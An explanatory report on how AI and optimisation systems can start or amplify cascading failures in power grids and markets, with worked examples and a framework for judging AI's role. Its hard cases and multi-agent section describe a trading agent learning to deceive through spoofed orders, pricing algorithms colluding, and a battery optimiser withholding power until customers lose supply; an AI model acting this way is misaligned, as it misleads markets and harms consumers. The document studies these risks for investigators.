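# Accidental cascading failures caused by AI optimisation systems in power grids and markets

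## Power grids, markets and the AI systems that optimise them

A cascading failure is a chain in which each failure shifts load, losses or selling onto other parts of a system and makes them fail too. Electricity grids and financial markets are both prone to cascading failures, and software now makes many of the moment-to-moment decisions in both. Much of that software consists of optimisation systems, which choose actions to raise or lower a stated quantity, such as cost or profit, within given limits. An optimisation system can start or worsen a cascade even when it does exactly what its owner asked and nobody intends harm.

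A petrol shortage shows the parts of a cascade on a small scale. Suppose a delivery lorry breaks down and one of a town's filling stations runs dry. The breakdown is the trigger, the event that starts a cascade. The station's customers drive on to the next one, which empties sooner than it should, and other drivers see the queue and top up early. Their topping up is an amplifier, which is anything that makes a disturbance larger after it has started. The severity of the shortage depends mostly on the loop gain, which is the size of the next round of a disturbance divided by the size of the last. If 100 worried drivers alarm 80 more, the gain is 0.8. The rounds then run 100, 80, 64 and so on, and the panic dies out after about 500 drivers in all. (For a gain g below 1, the total is the first round divided by 1 − g.) With a gain of 0.95, the same first round of 100 leads to a total of 2,000.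 Above 1, each round is larger than the last, and the panic stops only when the petrol or the drivers run out. So a town can be very close to a severe shortage without any visible sign of it, and the size of the trigger is a poor guide to the size of the shortage.

### How a grid stays in balance

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so power stations, batteries and other sources have to feed in as much power as customers draw, second by second. Frequency, the number of cycles that alternating current completes each second, shows how well the two match. It is normally 50 in Europe and 60 in North America, and conventional generators spin in step with it. When customers draw more than the sources supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning generators, so they slow down and frequency drops across the whole network. A surplus speeds them up. Voltage, the electrical pressure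 that drives current through a line, varies more locally. It can fall too low in one district and climb too high in another while frequency stays normal, so a region can lose power even when the grid has plenty of generation.

Dispatch is the choice of which plants run, and how hard. Operators start from a forecast of demand and take the cheapest plants first, as far as the wires allow. Take a town that needs 100 megawatts. A distant plant can supply up to 60 at £20 per megawatt-hour and a local one up to 80 at £50, so the cheapest plan takes 60 from the distant plant and 40 from the local one, for £3,200 an hour. If the line from the distant plant can safely carry only 50, the split becomes 50 and 50 and the bill £3,500. Real dispatch is a much larger version of the same problem:

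minimise Σ cᵢpᵢ, subject to Σ pᵢ = D, 0 ≤ pᵢ ≤ Pᵢ and |fₗ| ≤ Fₗ

Here pᵢ is the output of plant i, cᵢ its cost and Pᵢ its maximum; D is demand; fₗ is the flow on line l and Fₗ the most that line may carry. In the small example, every megawatt of unused capacity on the line costs £30 an hour, so the cheapest plan fills the line to its limit. Cost minimisation tends to do this, which is harmless as long as the limit is right and the forecast holds, but forecasts are sometimes wrong. Kroposki (2025), in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, put the Texas winter peak of February 2021 at 69 gigawatts, against 57 in a typical winter and 67 in an extreme one.

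The main defence against surprises is the N-1 criterion, the rule that a grid must keep working after the loss of any single component. For example, if two parallel lines into a city can carry 100 megawatts each, N-1 limits their combined load to 100, because if one fails the other must carry the full load. At a combined load of 140, the lines would work normally until one failed and left the other 40% over its rating. The rule is expensive because it leaves half of the lines' capacity idle on an ordinary day, and it does not cover two losses at once.

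Protection systems are the automatic equipment that disconnects a line, plant or load when a measured value leaves a set range. They often act within a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to approve, to prevent damage to equipment. An overloaded line, for example, heats up, sags and may touch a tree. But each disconnection shifts power flow elsewhere and puts more strain on neighbouring components. Grid rules therefore call for plants and large customers to stay connected during brief voltage or frequency disturbances, which is called ride-through. If frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect blocks of customers to keep the rest supplied.

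### How a market matches buyers and sellers

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, bond or contract, listing the prices and quantities at which traders offer to buy (bids) and sell (asks). Suppose the bids for a share are 300 at $99.98, 400 at $99.95 and 300 at $99.80. Someone who sells 1,000 shares at once uses up all three, and the price falls 18 cents. Many of those bids will come from market makers, firms that post bids and asks at the same time and profit from the gap between them. They lose money when prices move sharply against them, so they widen the gap or withdraw when markets are volatile. If the two lower bids vanish and the next one is at $98, the same sale moves the price by $1.98, eleven times as far. Liquidity, the amount a trader can buy or sell without moving the price far, is usually plentiful in calm markets and falls when market makers withdraw.

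Leverage means investing with borrowed money. For example, a fund puts in £10 million of its own, borrows £90 million and buys £100 million of bonds. Its lender requires the fund's own money to stay at or above 10% of the holding. If bond prices fall 5%, the holding is worth £95 million, the debt is still £90 million, and the fund's own share has halved to £5 million. The lender then makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral, for £4.5 million. If the fund doesn't have it, it must sell £45 million of bonds, nearly half its holding, and such forced selling can push the price down for everyone else. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, hedge funds that were cutting their leverage contributed to that year's rise in French government bond yields (yields rise as prices fall), although little of the trouble spread to other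 markets.

Failures spread differently in grids and markets. In a grid, power reroutes almost instantly according to physical laws, over a network whose layout the operator knows. In a market, selling spreads through contracts and people's expectations, both of which can change during the event.

### Four kinds of optimisation system

| Kind | How it arrives at an action | Example on a grid | Example in a market |
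|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Applies thresholds and formulas that a person wrote | A home battery that charges whenever the price drops below a set level | An order that sells once the price falls to a set level |
| Mathematical solver | Calculates the best answer to a written objective under written limits | Least-cost dispatch | A program that picks the portfolio with the highest expected return for a given risk |
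| Reinforcement learning | Repeats what earned a high score during training by trial and error | An emergency controller that has learned which customers to disconnect | A program that has learned how to split a large order so that it moves the price least |
| LLM agent | A large language model reads the situation, plans, and calls other software | An agent that checks requests to take plants and lines out of service | An agent that manages a portfolio |

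A person can read a fixed rule and predict what it will do, but can't always predict what thousands of copies will do together, such as when whole fleets of batteries respond to the same price. A solver finds the best answer to the problem as written, so its mistakes usually come from the forecast, costs or limits that people gave it. Reinforcement learning produces a large set of learned numbers instead of a readable rule, and good scores in training are weak evidence of how it will perform in conditions that training didn't include. The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) calls a grid controller of this type, meant for emergencies and real-time use, HADREC.

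*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM agents as working in a loop in which they observe the state of the environment, reason about it, act through commands or tools, and update a memory. It notes that errors can build up from one round to the next and that some actions are irreversible. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection. A grid must stay within line capacities and balance supply and demand exactly at every step, and an instruction in a prompt cannot enforce this because a language model produces a plausible continuation of a text. The paper proposes surrounding the model with solvers and hard checks, and adding more as the model gains authority. It is conceptual and does not test this design, but the objection looks right for dispatch, where a nearly feasible plan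 is of no use.

In practice, these kinds of system are combined. FERC's *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), a set of slides from the US federal energy regulator's website, describes LLM agents that assemble grid planning studies while existing power-system tools do the calculations. Argonne National Laboratory's GridMind assistant for grid operators divides the work in the same way, and the laboratory tested it on standard grid models with several language models. Machine-learned forecasts are also used. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, presents machine learning as a way to improve forecasts and provide recommendations to operators. A forecasting model does not choose actions, so it is not itself an optimisation system, but its errors will affect the output of a solver that uses its forecasts.

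### Advice and direct control in late 2026

An AI agent, in the strict sense, is an optimisation system that learns or reasons its way to actions and carries them out without approval of each one. Vendors use the word more loosely. Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, a German trade article of September 2026, proposes access rights as the test, meaning whether the system can only read data or can also write it. The article describes a control-room agent from the Fraunhofer institute IOSB-AST that could only read data in its pilots. It also describes a grid-planning pilot whose software transfers details from scanned documents into the planning data, which gave it more power to change something than the control-room agent had. Dai and colleagues add two questions worth asking of any deployment: whether the system can commit its operator to an action, and who can override it.

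By that test, the oldest software has most of the direct control. Protection systems disconnect equipment automatically. In large US power markets, a solver recalculates dispatch about every five minutes and sends each plant a new target while operators watch. For decades, trading algorithms built on rules and solvers have chosen and sent orders without a human approving each one.

LLM agents now advise grid operators. The clearest case is the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which began a pilot for outage management with the software firm OATI in 2025, as Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) reported that July. The system was in production by the summer of 2026. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports more than 500 requests a day to take generation out of service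 and another 200 for transmission, with about 3,000 outages active at any time and each day's reviews taking some 40 hours of analysts' time. Each night the agents now go through 500-odd next-day requests in under eight minutes, flag anomalies and write reports, while human reviewers keep the final authority. Khuhro, an OATI executive, gives figures for the agents' speed but not for how often they miss a dangerous combination of outages. Asked about such misses, members of an industry panel he describes said that operators should compare the agents with older methods and keep people as a second line of defence. That defence weakens if reviewers come to read only what the agents flag. A speaker from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on the same panel warned that stale data could lead to invalid answers from the agents and potentially to cascading failures.

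Other uses of AI on the grid follow a similar pattern and are further from the control room. Duke Energy, a large US utility, uses AI agents to prepare studies of new connections. The supplier says this cuts data preparation from about two weeks to hours, and engineers make the final decisions, according to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* (September 2026). Utilities also use AI to rank maintenance jobs and forecast demand, as Wilden (2026) reported in October in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*. One expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why", which would seriously hamper an investigation after an accident. The research literature has a similar focus. The four case studies in Ghosh and Mittal (2025), *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Engineering*,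 cover power-system studies, substation lighting, bills of quantities and the pricing of battery swaps. None of these examples puts a learning system in direct control of a live transmission grid, but they are not a full survey, and there is no public count of AI use in grid operation to match the one for British finance.

That count is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published on 26 October. Of 196 responding firms, 86% use AI. The more detailed answers come from 105 of them, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that they describe the participants and not the whole sector. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) breaks down the use of agents by how much freedom they have:

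| What the agents may do | Share of full-survey firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can run several types of agent. Two per cent of the 105 firms is about two firms. The 46% is easier to overlook but probably matters more, because agents that operate within restrictions can still take actions. Firms mostly use agents for internal productivity, coding and customer messages, and fewer than 10% have or plan agents that execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). These headline figures classify agents by autonomy, not technique, so they don't show how much reinforcement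 learning is used in live trading.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) that summarises a *Financial Times* report of 13 November. The restriction applies to newer AI systems, and the firms still use conventional algorithms to trade.

Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*, a local news report, reports that 30% of firms already use agentic AI and another 25% are piloting it, mostly for research, drafting, software and workflow but also for some trading-related tasks. FCA's *The Mills Review*, from July 2026, describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. In April, Breeden (2026) wrote for the Bank of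 England, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk. In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still called the use of agents in systemically important functions limited.

Firms have come to depend on shared AI suppliers faster than they have given AI systems autonomy. Third parties provide 53% of the AI systems that British firms rate as most important. Three companies account for 79% of the reported relationships with cloud and computing providers, and three account for 54% of those with suppliers of AI models. This dependence can lead to correlated behaviour, in which many agents act the same way at the same time because they share data, models, goals or settings. A faulty update from one supplier could make several firms miscalculate their risks at once, even if a person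 approves each trade. For the third-party systems they rate as highly important, 81% of firms rely on the vendor's assurances and contract terms, and only a minority have tested a plan for leaving their cloud provider.

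## Deciding whether a failure was an accident and what part AI played

After a blackout or a market crash, whether anyone meant to do harm is a separate question from whether an AI system caused the failure, though arguments about AI often conflate the two. A saboteur may need only a simple timer, and a learning system may run throughout an accident without affecting it. It is easier to determine intent first and then work out what the AI contributed.

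### Intent

An accident is harm that no person involved intended, while an attack is harm that someone set out to cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe a similar split between misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where AI systems behave in unintended ways. They argue that this leaves out structural risk, in which a technology makes harm more likely by changing people's incentives or surroundings, even if the technology works as designed and nobody misuses it.

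One way to recognise structural risk is to ask whether one person acting differently would have prevented the harm. A more careful engineer might have prevented an accident, and a criminal without access could not have misused the system. But if trading firms have all dropped a slow safety check to keep up with their rivals, a single firm that restores it loses business and makes the market hardly any safer.

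Events that look like accidents often have structural causes too. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to later findings that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. It therefore makes sense to use "structural" as an extra label for accidents and attacks rather than as a separate category.

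Calling something an accident doesn't clear anyone of blame. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the blog post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Cases where people know of a danger and go ahead anyway are harder to classify. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Innovating Our Way to a Meltdown* presented the 2008 financial crisis as a systems accident, drawing on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow himself disagreed, and in *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010) he blamed key people who knew how much risk they were imposing on their firms, their clients and society. By a definition based on intent, the crisis was still an accident, because gambling with other people's money is different from wanting them to lose it. But the label leaves out what Perrow objected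 to, so an investigator should also record what the people in charge knew and when they knew it.

### Normal accidents

Perrow's theory is about failures in which nobody did anything seriously wrong. He developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Accidents, Normal* (2001) explains that four things failed there. Three had failed before, and staff could easily have handled any one of them on its own. Together they produced misleading readings. The operators made matters worse by following their training, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

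Perrow called such events normal accidents because the structure of the system makes them inevitable in the long run, even if they are rare. The system has to be complex, meaning that its parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that it has so little slack or time to spare that one failure quickly leads to others. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people can understand why it failed, while a university is complex but has enough slack to find a substitute for an absent teacher. He thought that most accidents, even in dangerous industries, come from ordinary component failures that people could have prevented.

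Grids and automated markets have both properties to some degree. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) points out that a disturbance in Atlanta can show up in frequency measurements in Albany. The ability to replace one plant's output with another's loosens the coupling, however. In *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (2022), Min and Borch draw on 189 interviews and fieldwork at a trading firm. They conclude that automated markets are prone to normal accidents, partly because competing algorithms all respond to the same data.

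The main objection comes from research on high-reliability organisations, which began at Berkeley in the mid-1980s. Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she and her colleagues studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant because these ran dangerous operations with very few errors. They attributed this to practices such as constant training, cross-checks and letting the most expert person decide in an emergency. If good organisation can prevent disasters for long periods, disasters are not inevitable. However, Roberts concedes that most of this research is on organisations already thought to be reliable. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell whether the practices explain the success.

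*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) faults both Perrow and his critics for classifying whole industries instead of particular designs. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Air traffic control, which his critics often cite, is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft.

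This view seems the most useful for an investigator because it treats coupling as something people choose. The N-1 criterion, for example, protects slack that cost-minimising software would otherwise use up. If someone calls a failure a "normal accident", the investigator should therefore ask who removed the slack and why.

### AI's part in the failure

An AI system can contribute to a cascade in several ways, and one system may play more than one part.

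| AI's part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Its action started the cascade | An agent shuts down a power station because of a faulty reading |
| Amplifier | The cascade began elsewhere and the AI made it larger | Trading agents sell because the price has fallen |
| Failed defence | It had the job of preventing or limiting the cascade and did not | An agent that reviews planned outages misses a dangerous combination |
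| Large consumer of electricity | Its computers added demand, but it made none of the decisions that spread the failure | A data centre's demand leaves the grid short of reserves |

For instance, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that high-speed trading algorithms contributed to the 2010 Flash Crash but did not cause it, which would make them amplifiers.

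An investigator can use a counterfactual test to find out how much the AI mattered. This means rerunning the event in a simulation with the same weather, demand, network and initial fault, but with a simpler controller or a human in place of the AI. Suppose a fault disconnects 100 megawatts and the AI controllers react with a loop gain of 0.95, so that 2,000 megawatts are lost in all. If fixed rules would have had a gain of 0.8, the total loss would have been 500 megawatts. The AI then accounts for 1,500 megawatts of the loss, even though it didn't start the cascade.

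Replacing the AI with a fixed rule isolates the effect of learning or reasoning, while replacing it with a human also includes the effects of speed and scale. Runaway behaviour alone is not evidence of sophisticated AI. Two simple pricing programs on Amazon once drove the price of a biology textbook to $24 million by reacting to each other's prices. If one program charges 1.3 times its rival's price and the rival charges 0.99 times the first one's, the price rises by about 29% every round without either program learning anything.

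### Sound agents that fail together

The test is harder to apply when several systems are involved, because agents that work well alone can still fail as a group. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, where drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, where they pull over to the left. When the two models had to clear a path together, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, although each was following the rules it had learned. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40.

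Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination, in which agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. They use "conflict" for agents with different goals that fail to reach an outcome that would leave some better off and none worse off, and "collusion" for agents that cooperate where they should compete. Two of the seven risk factors they list matter especially for cascades: network effects, such as shared models that fail in the same way, and destabilising dynamics, such as feedback between systems that adapt to each other.

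Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, sorts failures by mechanism instead:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Agents together push a system into a state that at least one did not anticipate | Batteries charge at the same time and overload a line |
| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals get in each other's way | Two scheduling agents compete for the same repair crew |
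| Adversarial optimisation | One agent exploits the gaps in another's model | A trader starts a price movement to draw in algorithms that follow trends |
| Input spoofing and filtering | One agent gives another false evidence, or hides true evidence | A trader places orders and cancels them before anyone can accept |
| Goal co-option | One agent takes control of a system that another relies on | An intruder changes what a controller is trying to achieve |

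Accidental steering and coordination failure can happen without a hostile agent. In one of Manheim's models of accidental steering, each agent raises its own quantity and can't see the others'. All the agents benefit as the total grows towards a threshold, but they all lose once the total passes it.

Suppose ten battery owners share a line that can carry 75 megawatts, and a low price prompts each battery to charge at 8 megawatts. The total is 80, and the line overloads. If any one battery had waited, the total would have been 72, so every battery counts as a cause under the counterfactual test. If each battery charges at 9 megawatts instead, the total is 90, and removing any one still leaves 81, so no single battery counts as a cause under the test. Investigators can fix this by also testing whether the overload would have happened if all the similar controllers had been replaced together.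 If only the joint replacement prevents the overload, the cause is the controllers' correlated behaviour, and the risk is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) examines an imagined smart grid for patterns such as herding by trading agents and tacit collusion in the energy market. The scenarios suggest what an investigator might look for, but they provide no evidence of how often these patterns occur.

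### Five hard cases

A power cut stops 10,000 electric-car chargers, all run by one company's AI. When power returns, they restart at once, each drawing 7 kilowatts, and the sudden 70-megawatt load causes a second cut. This is an accident, and the chargers are an amplifier. Whether AI made a difference depends on what the company would really have installed instead. A basic rule that restarts each charger as soon as power returns would have caused the same surge, but a rule with a random delay of up to half an hour would have spread it out. If the company would have used the basic rule, the fault lies in giving 10,000 devices the same setting, and the AI's learning is irrelevant.

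Software trained to maximise a grid battery's profit learns to withhold power. Selling all 100 megawatt-hours at £80 each would earn £8,000, but selling only 70 raises the price to £130 and earns £9,100. One evening, withholding the other 30 leaves the grid short, and the operator has to disconnect customers. If nobody at the company knew about the strategy, this is an accident, with the software as the trigger, or as an amplifier if a shortage had already begun. If managers noticed and left it running, they knowingly accepted the risk, and if they wanted the shortage because it was profitable, it was not an accident. A simple rule to sell above a set price would not have produced this strategy, but a human trader might well have found it. The risk is also structural, because the same strategy would be profitable for other batteries in that market. Manheim's types of failure fit this case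 poorly, because he counts something as a failure only when an agent harms its own interests, and here withholding power increases the agent's profit.

Learned behaviour of this general kind may already have raised prices in a real market. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in areas with two competing stations, according to research that Hammond and colleagues cite as strong evidence of learned collusion.

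A trading agent can learn to manipulate prices without being taught to, as one did in an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe. If such an agent places misleading orders, other algorithms react and the price collapses, the agent is the trigger. A fixed rule would not have developed the tactic, and a human who used it would probably have meant to deceive. The mechanism is input spoofing, as in an attack, but the collapse is an accident under the definition because no person intended harm. This classification is uncomfortable, particularly if the agent is a language model whose written reasoning includes a plan to mislead. Hammond and colleagues note a similar difficulty with collusion, where it can be hard to attribute intent to simple trading algorithms and existing law may not apply. The best an investigator can do is record the human intent and the mechanism separately.

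Intent is clearer when an outsider publishes a false report that a bank is failing and dozens of honest trading agents sell its shares. If the outsider wanted the price to fall, this is an attack that the agents amplified. If the agents were also supposed to check the news, they failed as a defence. But the outsider may have hoped for a 2% fall and set off a 20% crash that spread to other banks. The attack then contains an accident, so one label for the whole event would be misleading. Human traders might also have believed the report, so the test of AI's role has to compare how fast and how uniformly humans and agents would have sold.

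In the final case, a lightning strike causes a brief voltage dip, and several data centres running AI switch to backup power to protect their equipment. The grid suddenly has too much generation, and frequency and voltage rise. This is an accident in which AI is only a large consumer of electricity, provided that ordinary protection systems disconnected the data centres. Data centres of the same size and with the same settings would have had the same effect if they had been doing other work. If an AI agent chose to disconnect them, AI was an amplifier. Either way, each operator acted sensibly for its own site. Min and Borch describe the same paradox in markets, where practices that make one trading firm more reliable can make the whole market less stable.

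The counterfactual test also requires records good enough to replay the event, and Wilden's expert warned that most utilities may lack them. Without such records, an investigator can often still establish that nobody intended harm, but should record the AI's part as unknown. The investigator should not infer that the AI caused a blackout because it was in control at the time, or that it didn't because logs are missing.

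## Finding how optimising systems can destabilise a power grid

An optimisation system can destabilise a grid in at least five ways. Ordinary automation is enough for all but one, the failure of a trained controller in conditions its training did not cover. Simple devices can do as much harm as sophisticated ones if there are enough of them.

### Many devices following one price

Some customers pay a price that changes every few minutes with the wholesale market, and the software in their batteries, heaters and car chargers can respond to it automatically. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, showed that this creates a feedback loop. In the simplest version of their model, the grid operator assumes that demand in the next interval will be the same as in the last one. It finds the cheapest way to meet that demand and sets the price at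 the cost of the last unit. Customers then respond to the new price, which makes the forecast wrong, and the operator uses their changed demand to set the price after that. In symbols:

λ(t+1) = c′(D(λ(t)))

Here λ(t) is the price in interval t, D(λ) is the amount customers use at that price, and c′ is the cost of supplying one more unit.

Close to the normal price, straight lines are a good enough approximation. Let b be the number of megawatts by which demand falls when the price rises by $1, and s the number by which supply rises. If x is the gap between the actual price and the normal one, then:

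x(t+1) = −(b/s) · x(t)

Suppose s is 50, b is 40, and an error pushes the price $10 above normal, so customers use 400 megawatts less than usual. The operator plans for that lower demand, and the price drops to $8 below normal (400 divided by 50). Customers then use 320 megawatts more than usual, which raises the price to $6.40 above normal. The price's gap from normal goes from $10 to −$8, $6.40 and −$5.12, and keeps shrinking because b/s is 0.8, which is less than 1.

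If more households then buy batteries that respond to the price, b might rise to 60 and b/s to 1.2. The same shock would put the price $10 above normal, then $12 below, $14.40 above and $17.30 below. After ten five-minute intervals, the price would be about $62 from normal and demand about 3,700 megawatts from normal. Price caps and full batteries would eventually stop the swings from growing, but the grid would have to cope with large swings until then. The ratio b/s is the loop gain from the petrol example, except that here the price change also reverses direction each round.

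The general condition uses elasticity, the percentage change in a quantity when the price changes by 1%. The market is stable if the elasticity of demand, divided by that of supply, stays below 1 in size at every price:

θ* = max over λ of |ε_D(λ) / ε_S(λ)| < 1

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Roozbehani and colleagues give an example in which the ratio reaches 2 and the market is still stable, because part of the demand ignores the price. They prove this stability using a broader definition of elasticity. They also show that the limit on volatility is proportional to 1/(1 − θ*), so raising θ* from 0.8 to 0.95 quadruples the limit.

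Better forecasting did little to stabilise the market in the simulations. Once θ* exceeded 1.05, forecasts that combined demand from several past intervals could not make the market stable from every starting point, although they could still damp small disturbances at values up to about 3.

The risk depends on how many customers take part in real-time pricing. In one simulated day, with inflexible demand cut to 7.5% of its original level, volatility was 51 times as high as without real-time pricing. In another, with 70% of the inflexible demand left, it was 2.3 times as high. Roozbehani and colleagues conclude that a small group of customers on real-time prices would not do severe damage. Their model leaves out congested lines and limits on generators, and assumes that reserves never run out. Their results are a good reason to measure b and s before putting millions of devices on the same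 tariff, but they don't show that any existing tariff is unstable.

### Batteries and virtual power plants that bid

A virtual power plant is software that pools many small devices, such as home batteries and car chargers, and sells their combined output as if they were one power station. Its bidding algorithm forecasts prices and chooses the most profitable hours to buy and sell, as a large battery's does.

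Bidding can weaken the feedback loop. The loop exists because customers see the price but don't tell the operator beforehand how they will respond. A battery owner who offers to buy 50 megawatts below £30 and sell 50 above £90 gives the operator that information, which the dispatch solver can use when setting the price. Some response to price is also better than none. According to SMARD, the German energy regulator's market data site, small solar installations can threaten frequency stability because they feed in power regardless of demand, while large plants that sell directly have a reason to avoid a surplus.

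The remaining risks follow from how these markets work, and the examples here are hypothetical. Suppose twenty battery fleets of 100 megawatts each buy the same price forecast, and all charge until 6 p.m. and then discharge. Each fleet goes from drawing 100 megawatts to supplying 100, so the combined swing is 4,000 megawatts, twice the fleets' total capacity. The operator can see the switch coming from the bids, but other plants still have to reduce their output as fast as the batteries switch.

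Batteries can also be empty when the grid needs them. An algorithm that maximises expected profit will usually sell all the stored energy at the evening peak, because a power station is unlikely to fail an hour later. If one does fail, the batteries can't help replace its output. A grid operator that wants energy held back has to pay for it or require it.

A virtual power plant is also vulnerable because its bid relies on thousands of devices in other people's homes. If one faulty update stops them from responding, the operator loses the whole plant at once. A solver with a forecast can cause all of these problems, even if it doesn't learn. Learning matters more for strategic behaviour, such as the withholding of power described earlier.

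### Devices that switch at the same moment

A large enough sudden change in demand can endanger a grid even without feedback. Suppose 500,000 electric cars are plugged into 7-kilowatt chargers, and their software starts charging at midnight, when a cheap tariff begins. Together they draw 3.5 gigawatts, which the grid has to supply within seconds, much as if it had lost that much generation.

ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, sizes continental Europe's fast reserves to cover a 3-gigawatt loss of generation. About 430,000 of these chargers would match that loss.

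Exceeding 3 gigawatts does not automatically cause a blackout. ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on Continental Europe Region Security* states that mandatory disconnection of customers begins only at 49.0 hertz, 1 hertz below normal. A more likely danger is that the chargers use up the fast reserves and a power station fails a few minutes later. The danger comes mostly from the speed of the increase. If the same increase were spread over half an hour, it would be only about 2 megawatts a second, and ordinary dispatch would have time to respond.

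Chargers with different owners and AI models can still synchronise if they all act at the same round time, such as midnight. An assessor should therefore estimate how much load can change within ten seconds across all brands combined, because each company's fleet may look harmless on its own.

### A shared shut-off setting

Germany found a serious case of correlated behaviour in its solar power systems. Hundreds of thousands of inverters, which convert the panels' output into alternating current, were set to switch off when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This protection setting was sensible for a single inverter, since high frequency means that the grid has too much power, but with so many sharing it, they could all switch off at once.

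*Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), by FNN, a technical forum of the German engineering association VDE, estimated that about 315,000 systems needed new settings. Their combined capacity was about 9 gigawatts, three times the loss that the European grid is designed to survive. ENTSO-E's *Assessment of the System security with respect to disconnection rules* estimated that by the end of 2010, about 35 gigawatts of small-scale generation in continental Europe, mainly in Germany and Italy, had unsuitable high-frequency settings.

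On a sunny day with low demand, a disturbance that pushed frequency up to 50.2 hertz would have made the inverters disconnect together. A modest surplus of power would have become a shortage of several gigawatts, and frequency would have fallen sharply. Other plants had a similar defect at low frequency, known as the 49.5 hertz problem. The German economy ministry's *Grid-related ancillary services* says that 27 gigawatts would have shut down automatically in that case, and that operators could then no longer have stabilised the grid. In principle, the solar shutdown could have pushed frequency low enough to trigger this second shutdown.

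ENTSO-E said the risk of a partial or total blackout was real. It also noted that the faulty settings might have no effect until frequency moved more than 0.2 hertz from normal. Years of smooth operation therefore gave almost no evidence that the settings were safe.

The repair was slow and required grid operators, owners, installers and manufacturers to take part. A German ordinance of 2012 made local distribution grid operators responsible for having solar systems above 10 kilowatts changed, and pv magazine (2014) reported that, after delays, the work had reached 200,000 installations. According to pv Europe, the older systems now shut off at a range of frequencies, and newer ones reduce their output gradually as frequency rises. For example, if the shut-off points of 9 gigawatts of solar were spread evenly over one hertz, a rise of 0.1 hertz past the lowest point would disconnect 0.9 gigawatts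 instead of all 9.

None of this equipment was intelligent, or even optimising anything. Connected devices could repeat the problem faster, because a manufacturer can change the settings of a whole fleet overnight. The manufacturer could also correct a mistake much faster, if someone notices it before it disturbs the grid.

### Efficiency that uses up the safety margin

Three parallel lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, bring power into a city. If each carries 60 megawatts and one fails, the other two carry 90 each. If each carries 75 and one fails, the other two carry 112.5 each. One of them soon disconnects, and the last line then has to carry all 225 megawatts and disconnects too. The three lines can carry at most 200 megawatts, or 66.7 each, while meeting the N-1 criterion.

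With the lines at 75, no meter shows a problem, since every line is a quarter below its limit. If power from outside the city costs £20 per megawatt-hour and local power £50, as in the earlier dispatch example, importing 225 megawatts instead of 200 saves £750 an hour. A solver that has only the individual line limits will take that saving every time, while one that also has the N-1 limit will stop at 200. The same software can do either, depending on whether somebody has entered the N-1 limit and kept it up to date.

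Learned controllers raise the same issue, because much of the research on them starts from a task that doesn't require the grid to be ready for the loss of a component. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that this is true of the basic task in the best-known series of contests. Some contests add a simulated opponent that disconnects lines, which teaches controllers some caution but doesn't check every possible loss.

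Many of these controllers also do nothing until a line reaches a set loading, often 95%. With the three lines at 75%, such a controller would not act, even though a single fault would have caused the grid to lose all three.

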